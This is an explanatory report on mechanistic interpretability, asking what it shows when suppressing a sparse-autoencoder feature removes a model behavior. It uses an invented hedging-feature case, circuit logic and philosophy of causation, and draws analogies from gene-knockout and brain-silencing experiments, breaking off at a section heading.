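# What successful feature suppression does and does not prove about a model behavior

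## What is a feature, and how do researchers suppress one?

Feature suppression is an experimental method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A feature is a quantity inside a language model that tracks a property of the text, such as whether it is in French. To suppress a feature, a researcher lowers or removes that quantity while the model runs, then compares the output with that of the unedited model. Often a behavior disappears, and the researcher concludes that the feature produces it. The strength of that conclusion depends on what the edit changed and how the researcher decided that the behavior had gone.

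### Features as directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. At every token position it holds a long list of numbers, the vector h. Each layer computes something from h and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in this form, leaving out some rescaling steps:

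h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at a single position. Each part of the model adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Because the parts only add to the stream, the output of one component can affect any later component, not just the next one (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). An edit to the stream at layer 10 therefore changes the input to every later layer.

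A feature such as "French" usually does not appear in a single entry of the activation vector h. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions. A direction is a vector v of length 1 that mixes many entries in fixed proportions, and the product h·v measures how far h points that way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, h is roughly a sum of such feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the current input. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

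A model may also represent more features than h has entries, which is called superposition. Their directions then cannot all be perpendicular. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −1/2, so a measurement along one direction also picks up half the value of each other active feature, with the sign reversed.

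Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it. Their definition therefore assumes the causal role that a suppression experiment is supposed to test. This report uses a weaker definition, in which a feature is a direction or learned unit that tracks some property of the input or output. That definition leaves open whether the model uses the feature.

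### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher who already has a property in mind, such as refusal, can find a direction for it by taking the average activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average on prompts that it answers. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. An SAE is a separate, smaller network that they train on activations from one place in the model, and it has two halves.

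The encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. In the standard version it computes a = ReLU(W·h + b), where W and b are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few numbers that remain:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + a constant

Each item in this dictionary is a latent. Its activation a measures how strongly the feature is present at a given token. Its decoder direction d is the same for every input, and *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes it as specifying how the model's activation space represents the feature. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), where the first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes total activation. Designers usually fix every d at length 1 because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions,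 without becoming any sparser.

The reconstruction is never perfect, and the difference, h − ĥ, is called the error term. Researchers usually leave it in place when they edit a latent, so that only the product a·d changes.

People or automated pipelines name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active, because this training does not give it a meaning. The name is a hypothesis, and the latent itself is to some extent a hypothesis too. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features come back.

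### The edits

Four common edits to a single latent are the same operation with different target values. If a is the latent's current activation and c is the target value, the edit changes the model's activation vector h to h' = h + (c − a)·d, where d is the latent's decoder direction. Projection and steering need only a direction v, which doesn't have to come from an SAE.

| Edit | Edited activation | What it does |
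|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | h' = h − a·d | Removes the latent's contribution |
| Clamping | h' = h + (c − a)·d | Holds the latent at a chosen value c on every input |
| Mean ablation | h' = h + (m − a)·d | Sets the latent to its average m over some reference texts |
| Patching | h' = h + (a* − a)·d | Gives the latent the value a* that it takes on another input |
| Projection | h' = h − (h·v)v | Leaves nothing along v |
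| Steering | h' = h + αv | Shifts the activation by a fixed amount; subtracts v if α is negative |

Zero ablation and projection are different edits, despite sounding alike. Suppose a two-dimensional model has latents d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with activations 2 and 5. Ignoring the constant and the error term, h = (5, 4). Zeroing the first latent leaves (3, 4), the second latent's contribution. A later layer that measures h·d₁ still gets 3, because d₂ points partly in the same direction as d₁. Projecting out d₁ leaves (0, 4), so the later layer gets 0. But projection also removes part of the second latent's contribution, so h·d₂ is 3.2, compared with 5 after zero ablation.

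Steering differs from both. It shifts the activation by the same amount at every token, whereas zero ablation changes nothing where the latent is inactive. With a large enough α, steering can push the activation to values that no ordinary input produces. The replacement value also matters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, deleting the activations' leading direction of variation raised prediction loss from 3.93 to 4.73, while resetting it to its average at the same token position left the loss at 3.93.

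For patching, researchers usually pair a clean prompt, which elicits the behavior, with a corrupted prompt, which differs from it as little as possible but calls for a different answer. They then copy one internal value from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether that value accounts for the difference in answers. Researchers apply the same replacements to single latents and to whole components, such as attention heads.

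How well a latent tracks a property is a poor guide to what editing it will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, gave Google's Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", to which it assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that uses only unedited activations and outputs selected 39 latents for the task. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd, an edit one-quarter the size, raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the results, but their tests on four model-SAE pairs also support this conclusion. When zeroing a latent had any effect, a linear fit to unedited data predicted the direction of the change correctly in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's own gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes, were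 correct in 91–97%.

### Scoring a behavior

Researchers need a numerical measure of a behavior to say that it has gone. One measure is the share of prompts on which the behavior occurs. Another is the logit difference between two tokens. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a candidate next token before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits measures how much more likely the model makes one token than the other.

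The logit gap and the rate at which the model answers "Probably" can give different results. Suppose the logit for "Probably" exceeds the logit for "Yes" by 2.0, which makes "Probably" about 7.4 times as likely. An edit that cuts the gap to 0.2 leaves it only 1.2 times as likely. If these are the two most likely tokens and the model always outputs the most likely one, the rate does not change, even though most of the preference is gone. A much smaller edit, from 0.1 to −0.1, flips the answer.

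Researchers average whichever measure they choose over a set of prompts. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of the average score after the edit to the average score before it. The prompt set is thus part of the definition of the behavior, and a claim that a feature is necessary is a claim about those prompts. Li and Subramani use 1,000 examples per task to select which components to ablate and measure the damage on 200 others, so that they do not test their selection on the examples they used to make it.

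Hedging is an example of how much these decisions matter. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes hedging language as words or phrases that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly", but this definition is hard to apply when counting hedges. For a study of medical notes, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), researchers merged two earlier word lists into 536 hedging terms, and three reviewers labeled each one. Their agreement was substantial but far from complete (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They labeled only 386 of the terms "toward greater uncertainty", while 46, including "definitely", indicated less uncertainty. A program that counted every word on the list would therefore score a confident answer containing "definitely" as a hedge.

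Prompts matter at least as much, since a different set of questions can double the hedging rate with no edit to the model. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Among right answers, the rate was 8.2% when the question was complete and 16.4% when it left out something needed to identify its subject.

### An invented case: the hedging feature

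Suppose a researcher finds an SAE latent in a chat model that is most active on phrases like "it may be" and "I am not certain", and names it the hedging feature. On a fixed set of 1,000 factual questions, the unedited model hedges 60% of its answers. Setting the latent to zero on every token reduces this to 10%, a necessity score of about 0.83.

The case is made up, but researchers have run similar experiments. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), they steered a model with an "ambiguity" vector while it explained its interpretation of a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth date. The explanation identified no ambiguity without the vector, but with it described the phrasing as slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title.

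Suppressing the hedging feature produced a large drop in hedging, and we can assume the drop is repeatable. The result is still consistent with at least four explanations of the model's behavior.

The feature may produce hedging, as its name suggests. On this account, earlier layers estimate how uncertain the answer is and write the estimate along the direction d, and later layers turn it into words like "possibly".

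But the edit may have damaged something else. If zeroing the latent makes all answers very short, the hedges will disappear along with every other qualifying phrase, even if the latent has no special connection to uncertainty.

Alternatively, the feature may contribute to many behaviors. A latent that activates when a question has no settled answer could contribute to hedging, requests for clarification and refusals. The researcher named it after hedging because they measured only that behavior.

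The feature may also be one of several that jointly produce the behavior. Suppose three latents each add 1 to a total, and the model hedges only when the total exceeds 2.5. Zeroing any one of them lowers the total to 2 and stops the hedging. Three laboratories could therefore each suppress a different latent and mistakenly report it as the single feature responsible for hedging.

More than one of these accounts can be true at once. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the mere presence of information in the activations to an account that correctly predicts the effects of new interventions. Ablation and steering count as evidence at the fifth level only if the edit changes the behavior through the claimed pathway. The researcher has shown that hedging changed, but has not yet shown that it changed through that pathway.

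### The same question in genetics

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. A phenotype is an observable trait of an organism, such as its height or the number of its immune cells. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced both terms, and he held that any character with an identifiable gene should be a single trait. According to *Beyond Mendel* (Tautz, Pallares and colleagues, 2026), this outlook inspired Thomas Hunt Morgan to look for genes in fruit flies by causing mutations and seeing which trait changed. Classical geneticists came to define a gene by its mutant phenotype, meaning what goes wrong when the gene is broken. Calling something the feature for a behavior because suppressing it removes that behavior follows the same reasoning.

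Targeted methods came later. A knockout disables a chosen gene by changing its DNA. In 1990 two groups knocked out the mouse gene for β2-microglobulin, which abolished the expression of immune molecules called MHC class I. The mice developed normally but had very few CD8⁺ killer T cells. *Using mouse models to study function of transcriptional factors* reports a suitably narrow conclusion, that the mice needed MHC class I molecules to select CD8⁺ T cells but not for T cell development in general. Many researchers now make knockouts with CRISPR, a technique in which a short guide RNA brings a cutting enzyme to a chosen DNA sequence. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, and the gene stops working.

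A knockdown reduces a gene's product without changing the DNA. In RNA interference, small RNA molecules match the gene's messenger RNA, the copy the cell uses to build a protein, and cause the cell to destroy that copy or stop reading it. A morpholino is a synthetic strand that binds to messenger RNA and blocks either its translation into protein or its splicing, which cuts and joins the RNA into its final form. Biologists adopted morpholinos in the early 2000s, when they had no efficient way to mutate a chosen zebrafish gene (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017, *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish*). Suppressing a feature resembles a knockdown more than a knockout, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and its effect ends when the edit is removed.

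Geneticists faced this problem decades before interpretability researchers did, because they were already disabling single genes in organisms whose inner workings nobody had mapped. Targeted knockouts gave puzzling results almost from the start. *An RNAi-Based Approach to Down-Regulate a Gene Family In Vivo* estimates that 10–15% of knockout mice have no obvious phenotype. Sometimes this is because the mouse has a paralog of the disabled gene, a related gene that arose by duplication and may still do similar work. *Reverse-genetics studies of lncRNAs* notes that mice lacking only one of *Snx1* and *Snx2* are healthy enough to breed, but mice lacking both die as embryos.

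Sometimes, though, a knockout seems to have no effect because nobody tested the conditions in which the gene matters. *Dedicated transcriptomics combined with power analysis lead to functional understanding of genes* recounts that the biologist Lewis Wolpert used to respond to reports of a normal-looking knockout mouse by asking, "But did you take it to the opera?" Similarly, a latent whose removal changes nothing on trivia questions may matter a good deal on medical ones.

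## What follows logically when removing a feature removes the behavior?

The argument from the hedging experiment to a conclusion about the model has four steps:

1. Zeroing the latent changed the hedging feature and nothing else.
2. The model stopped hedging.
3. Therefore the model needed the feature in order to hedge.
4. Therefore the feature is part of the mechanism that produces hedging.

In step 1, "nothing else" can only mean nothing except what follows from the feature's new value, because every later layer takes the edited stream as input and will behave differently too. Step 2 is based on a score on a set of prompts, and in the invented case it overstates the result. Hedging fell from 60% of answers to 10%, so about 100 of the 1,000 answers still contained a hedge.

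Step 3 relies on the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis held that an event e causally depends on an event c if e would occur were c to occur, and would not occur were c not to occur. The unedited run tests the first condition and the suppressed run tests the second. But "not occurring" has no single meaning for a feature. Suppression can replace the feature's value with zero, its average, or its value from another prompt, and hedging may depend on the feature under one replacement but not under another.

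Step 4 infers that a feature is part of the mechanism because the behavior depends on it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that the literature on causality uses "mechanism" for the causal chain that links a cause to its effect, and argues that interpretability researchers should do the same. Dependence and membership in a mechanism don't imply each other. Removing a working part of the chain may leave the behavior unchanged, and a behavior may depend on something that nobody would count as part of how the model produces it.

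### AND circuits and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use two toy circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching* to illustrate the difference between causing a behavior and being needed for it. In each circuit, components A and B are either on (1) or off (0) and together determine an output Y. A clean prompt turns both on, and a corrupted prompt leaves both off.

| A | B | Y = A OR B | Y = A AND B |
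|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A suppression experiment starts in the top row, with the model intact, and switches one component off. In the OR circuit, removing either component leaves Y at 1, although each can turn Y on alone. Y turns off when the researcher removes either component of the AND circuit, although neither can produce Y by itself.

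The opposite experiment starts in the bottom row. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and restores one component to its clean value. This brings Y back in the OR circuit, whichever component is restored, but not in the AND circuit, which needs both.

Heimersheim and Nanda call the removal test noising and the restoration test denoising. Both tests end in the two middle rows of the table, but their results are opposite because removal compares those rows with the top row and restoration compares them with the bottom one. Removal therefore tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behavior, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient to restore it, so neither result implies the other.

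Even the two tests together can miss a cause. In the earlier example, three latents each add 1 to a total. They form an AND circuit at the original threshold of 2.5 and an OR circuit at 0.5. At 1.5, any two are enough, and neither test detects any of the three. Removing one from the intact model leaves a total of 2, so the model still hedges. Restoring one in the damaged run gives a total of 1, so the model still doesn't hedge.

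The order of the layers also matters. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Removing the output of either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron repairs the completion, but restoring the head does not. The neuron's restored value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so the neuron passes the test of sufficiency even though it needed the head to reach that value.

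Real models contain approximate versions of these circuits. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for connections that mattered for completing sentences with the right name. They labeled a connection AND if only the removal test found it, OR if only the restoration test found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing a single OR connection did little. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one, as expected if each contributes separately.

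### Causes that a removal test misses

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller borrows the standard example from Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle, and vice versa, so by Lewis's test for dependence the shattering depends on neither throw.

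In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock destroys the target before Billy's arrives. A researcher can discover Billy's role by removing Suzy's rock and searching again. Overdetermination is harder to detect because removing any one cause doesn't show the researcher where to look next. Testing every pair among 10,000 latents would take almost 50 million experiments, and some behaviors might require removing larger groups.

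Overdetermination can occur with graded effects as well as on-off switches. Mueller describes two neurons, either of which can push a third most of the way to its upper limit. Suppose a model is choosing between a hedged and an unhedged answer, and the hedged answer's logit minus the unhedged answer's is −3 when neither of two neurons is active. Each neuron adds 6 to this difference. With both active, the difference is 9 and the probability of hedging is above 99.9%. Removing one neuron lowers the difference to 3 and the probability to about 95%, which looks like a minor effect. Removing both lowers the probability to about 5%.

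In this example, the choice of measure hides the causes. A researcher who recorded the logit difference would see each removal subtract 6 and so would detect every cause. Mueller similarly concedes that causes in neural networks usually add up rather than being truly redundant, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small come closer to demonstrating it, but that model is small. They also report that such connections typically link backup paths for the same function, so some may be cases of preemption.

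Mueller recommends suppressing a component where it is active and injecting a high value where it is inactive, then counting it as a cause if either edit changes the behavior. This would identify both parts of an OR circuit, but would still miss the latents in the two-out-of-three case. Mueller also argues that overlooking even a few causes is a problem, because if models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, removal tests will systematically miss those kinds.

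### Two routes and no way to choose

Besides missing a cause entirely, an analysis can credit only one of two equal causes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyzes a network in which this happens. Components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the network outputs A OR B, so the output always equals the input. The task is to identify which components make up the circuit that produces the output.

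Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning that the network gives the same outputs when they ablate everything outside the circuit. If the proposed circuit is A alone, they set B to zero and the output still equals the input, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. B alone and the pair are also perfectly faithful. An empty circuit fails whenever the input is 1.

A second common criterion, minimality, selects the smallest faithful circuit. It rules out the correct answer, the pair of A and B, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. No simplicity criterion can break this tie, because swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged.

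Interventions on single components settle which proposed circuit is right, because each circuit predicts what will happen when a researcher sets A or B by hand. A circuit that leaves out a component predicts that setting that component will have no effect.

| Input and edit | Network's output | Prediction of A alone | Prediction of B alone | Prediction of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
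| Input 0, no edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, set B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit containing both components predicts every row correctly. The last two rows are ordinary suppression experiments, and neither changes the output. If A alone were the circuit, zeroing A would abolish the output, so the experiment refutes that hypothesis. Someone looking only for effects would miss this and conclude that neither component matters. A suppression that changes nothing can be good evidence that a component is not solely responsible for the output, though it is poor evidence that the component plays no role.

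This is easy in a network with two known components. In a large network, redundant routes may operate only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding interventions that tell them apart as an open problem. Until researchers find such interventions, the paper recommends reporting every circuit that fits the evidence. In this case, that means reporting that either route suffices.

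### Mackie's analysis of a cause

A feature can also be a cause without being necessary or sufficient in general. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire blamed on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. Together these conditions were enough to start a fire, but the others would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a cause an inus condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

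Applied to the invented case, the analysis looks like this:

hedging = (F AND C) OR Z

F means that the hedging feature is active. C stands for the other conditions F needs to produce hedging, such as later layers that turn its signal into words. Z stands for every set of conditions that would produce hedging without F. The formula reduces to the toy OR circuit when F needs no other conditions, and to the toy AND circuit when there is no Z.

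Suppose removing F stopped the model from hedging on a single prompt. With F removed, the part of the formula in brackets is false, so the model could hedge only through Z. It did not hedge, so Z was absent. It did hedge before the edit, so F and C must both have been present. This assumes that the edit changed neither C nor Z, which is the assumption in step 1 of the original argument.

The experiment does not identify C or show whether Z is present on other prompts. Mackie regards this kind of ignorance as normal. Investigators can know that a short circuit caused a fire without being able to list everything else the fire required or every other way it could have started.

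When two sufficient sets are present at once, the analysis gives no clear answer. Mackie's example is a man shot through the heart by two bullets at the same time. Each bullet is redundant given the other, but at least one was needed. Mackie thinks people would hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused the death, and that the ordinary concept of a cause does not settle such cases.

Mackie adds that a causal claim is always relative to a background, which he calls the causal field. For example, "What caused this man's skin cancer?" can mean "Why did he develop it now and not earlier?", and the answer may be a dose of radiation. It can also mean "Why did he develop it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not?" Radiation cannot be the answer to that question, because all of the men were exposed to it.

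The causal field matters for step 4 because suppressing a feature can also remove a background condition. Removing the oxygen from the house would have prevented the fire, just as preventing the short circuit would have, but investigators looking for what was different that night would not name oxygen as the cause. Similarly, a model may have a feature that is active on all ordinary English prose. If zeroing it makes the model answer in bare numbers, the hedges will disappear. The model needed the feature to hedge, but the feature cannot explain why it hedged on some questions and not others, since it was active on all of them.

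### The words "necessary" and "sufficient"

Neuroscientists have argued over whether "necessary" and "sufficient" suit experimental results. In logic, these words allow no exceptions. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor because no bachelor is married, and knowing that someone is a bachelor is sufficient to know that he is unmarried. In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study*, Grace Lindsay argues that brain experiments do not support such claims. A researcher may call a brainstem structure sufficient for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. The result may also depend on the unmeasured chemical state of other brain areas, so a slightly different set-up could lead to the opposite conclusion. Lindsay mentions Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara's proposal to use "indispensable" and "inducing" instead.

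Anderson and Sternberg (2019) defend the traditional terms in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, their reply to the Yoshiharas. They argue that the objection depends on the narrow meaning of the words in formal logic, whereas geneticists use them as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment.

The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" can be useful when researchers state their conditions, as a case from memory research shows. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* points out that anyone who relied on those studies could have missed that it can be sufficient for retrieval. An input to an OR circuit is likewise sufficient without being necessary. The paper describes a brain area that an animal can do without as dispensable "given a defined set of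 conditions".

The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests, since Lindsay concludes that sufficiency is always a conditional claim. The word "necessary" does little harm when a researcher names the inputs and the edit, but leaving them out changes the claim. About 100 answers still contained a hedge, which proves that the hedging feature is not logically necessary, even on the test questions. The necessity score of 0.83 is still a correct description of what happened when the researcher zeroed the latent on those questions.

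### What a clean positive result establishes

Suppose the hedging experiment went as well as it could have. The edit changed only the feature, the drop in hedging is repeatable, and the answers are otherwise normal. The researcher has then found a causal handle on hedging, meaning something whose manipulation changes the behavior. The experiment shows this only for setting the latent to zero on factual questions like those in the test. That may be enough for someone who only wants fewer hedges on such questions.

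Removing a feature can remove a behavior even if the feature does not compute that behavior. The latent may carry an estimate of uncertainty that earlier layers computed, much as the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit depends on the attention head before it. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had traced its ability to continue numbered lists to a set of features, including one in an attention layer that promotes the next item in a sequence. They scored features by their effect on the model's output, which did not show how that feature arose. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's own activation as the score. This showed that the first analysis had missed most of the computation, a chain that runs from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

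It also does not follow that the feature is the only route to the behavior. The experiment shows that the other routes, Z in Mackie's formula, were absent on the prompts where hedging stopped. Preventing the short circuit would have prevented that fire, but the oil stove could still start another. Similarly, medical questions might activate other features that produce hedging without the removed one.

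The claim that the model can no longer hedge is even stronger, because it covers every possible prompt. Even if suppression had removed every hedge from the 1,000 answers, the true rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The experiment would set no limit on the rate for other kinds of prompts. For example, the suppressed model might still express doubts about an answer if a user asked it to list them.

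## Did the edit work through the named feature or by damaging something else?

An off-target effect is one that occurs because an edit changed something other than its intended target. The argument about the hedging feature assumed there were no such effects, since its first step was that zeroing the latent changed only the hedging feature. If that step is false, hedging may have fallen because the edit damaged some other part of the model's processing. Side effects alone don't prove off-target damage, because a feature may have several real functions. Biologists have developed ways to distinguish off-target damage from a feature's other functions, partly by learning from their mistakes.

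### A cancer drug that worked without its target

Many kinds of tumor produce large amounts of the enzyme MELK. Settleman, Sawyers and Hunter (2018), in *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer*, counted 33 papers that presented it as a target for cancer drugs. RNA interference against MELK worked against cancer cells or tumors in 23 of them, and drugs that inhibit MELK did so in 19. Four clinical trials were designed to test one of these drugs, OTS167, in patients.

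Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017), in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, disabled the MELK gene itself with seven CRISPR guide RNAs. For comparison, they used three guides against Rosa26, a stretch of DNA that cells can do without. A375 melanoma cells doubled every 16.8 hours with the MELK guides and every 16.9 hours with the Rosa26 guides. Two breast cancer lines that earlier researchers had described as addicted to MELK also grew normally.

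A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an essential gene, so the team grew edited and unedited cells together and measured how quickly the edited ones disappeared. In seven breast cancer lines, cells with guides against two essential genes became 5 to 100 times rarer. Cells with MELK guides became at most 2.5 times rarer, similar to cells with Rosa26 guides.

OTS167 stopped cancer cells from growing, so Lin and colleagues gave it to cells with and without working MELK. In the breast cancer line Cal51, it took an average of 10 nanomolar to halve growth in cells with MELK and 11 nanomolar in cells without it. Clones with no detectable MELK protein were just as sensitive as normal cells.

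This test is decisive because its result depends on how OTS167 works. If the drug stops growth by blocking MELK, cells without MELK should resist it. If it works through something else, removing MELK should make no difference. Researchers can run the test without knowing what that something else is, as Lin and colleagues did. In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs* (2019), Lin, Giuliano and colleagues later applied the same test to a set of drugs in various stages of clinical testing. Every drug worked just as well in cells without its supposed target. They identified the real target of one, OTS964, as a different enzyme, CDK11.

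One objection is that the knockout cells had time to adapt. Growing a clone from a single cell takes weeks and favors cells that tolerate the loss, so MELK might still matter to a normal cell that loses it suddenly. Giuliano, Lin and colleagues tested this in *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity* (2018), using HTH-01-091, a much more selective inhibitor. A dose of 1 micromolar removed nearly all the MELK protein from normal cells without slowing their growth. Doses above about 5 micromolar did slow growth, but they slowed knockout cells just as much, so this effect was also off-target.

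The earlier papers probably agreed because they measured something easy to disrupt. Settleman and colleagues note that cell growth depends on many genes, so a reagent that hits the wrong one will often slow growth anyway. Cells also make most of their MELK while dividing. As Lin and colleagues point out, any treatment that stops cells before they divide will lower MELK levels, and a researcher could mistake this for a successful knockdown. Hedging may also be easy to disrupt, for example by an edit that shortens answers.

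A similar test works for steering vectors. Suppose a researcher reduces hedging by subtracting a vector v, and believes this works by lowering a feature with direction d. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and d = (1, 0), only the first component of v changes the feature. The researcher can subtract only the remainder, (0, 0.8), and hold the feature at its unedited value in this layer and later ones. If hedging falls as much as before, the vector worked without the feature, just as OTS167 worked without MELK. When v and d point in the same direction, there is no remainder, so the researcher has to hold fixed some later step through which the feature is supposed to act.

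### Cell death that looks specific

Some damage depends on the exact reagent, which makes it look like a specific effect. *p53 Activation by Knockdown Technologies* (Robu, Larson and colleagues, 2007) reports that about 15–20% of morpholinos, the synthetic strands that block a gene's messenger RNA, kill cells in the developing nervous system of zebrafish embryos.

One morpholino against the gene *wnt5* shortened the tail, as a mutation in *wnt5* does, but it also killed neural tissue, which the mutation does not. A second morpholino, which binds to a different part of the same gene's RNA, shortened the tail without killing neural tissue. The cell death therefore depended on the first morpholino's sequence, not on the loss of *wnt5*. A researcher who had compared only the first morpholino with a harmless one would have concluded that *wnt5* keeps neurons alive.

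Robu and colleagues traced the deaths to p53, a protein that can make cells kill themselves. When they also knocked down p53, most of the neural death disappeared but the tail was still short. Knocking down p53 did not prevent the cell death in the tail caused by losing another gene, *chordin*, so the control did not hide every kind of cell death. They then knocked down p53 alongside each of three little-known genes whose morpholinos had caused facial defects. The defects remained for two of the genes and became less common for the third, which suggests that the third gene's defects were at least partly a by-product of the neural death.

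The argument uses mutants as the standard of comparison, although biologists later disputed how far mutants compensate for a missing gene. It also relies on knowing that the damage occurs through p53. A researcher who edits a language model usually has no equivalent pathway to block.

The comparison between two morpholinos is easier to copy. A researcher could suppress hedging with a latent from one SAE, then with a matching latent from another, and trust only the effects that both edits produce. This is useful when the two edits are likely to cause different damage. But the MELK case is a reason not to rely on it too much, because RNA interference and inhibitors gave the same misleading result.

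### Skills that survive permanent loss but not sudden loss

An edit that directly affects only its target can also mislead, because it can disturb other parts that receive the target's output. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. They then injected the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The rats' performance dropped sharply, which would normally count as evidence that the skill depends on the motor cortex. But rats performed normally when tested 5–10 days after the researchers had destroyed their motor cortex.

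Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, made the discovery partly by accident. He damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that part of the brain completely to see whether this had the same effect as the drug, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*.

The team found the same pattern in zebra finches. When they silenced an area called Nif, which excites HVC, the area thought to generate the song's timing, the song broke down into something like the babbling of young birds. When they destroyed Nif instead, the birds resumed singing two days later and sang normally that first day. Neither the rats nor the finches had practiced in between, so they had not relearned the skill.

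To find out what happened in those two days, the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC fell immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. Resting activity recovered within hours, and the song was reliably back to normal by the second day. In a simulation, the team modeled HVC as a chain of neurons that each must reach a threshold before passing activity on. Without input from Nif, many neurons did not reach their thresholds, and the simulated song slowed or stopped early. Letting each neuron adjust its own threshold restored the song. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more often after the operation, as the simulation predicted, but the team could not rule out other explanations for the recovery.

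Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behavior needs its activity at the time but gets no essential information from it. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Silencing either kind of area can abolish the behavior. Silencing can also disturb neighboring neurons. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing neurons at one site in the visual cortex of monkeys destabilized the responses of untargeted neurons nearby, suppressing some and increasing others.

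Suppressing a feature resembles injecting muscimol more than destroying the area. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so later layers cannot recover as HVC did over two days. If the hedging feature is permissive, hedging will stay low for as long as the edit is in place. The researcher cannot learn whether the feature is permissive by waiting for hedging to recover, but can choose a replacement value that disturbs later layers less.

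### Why zero can be an abnormal value

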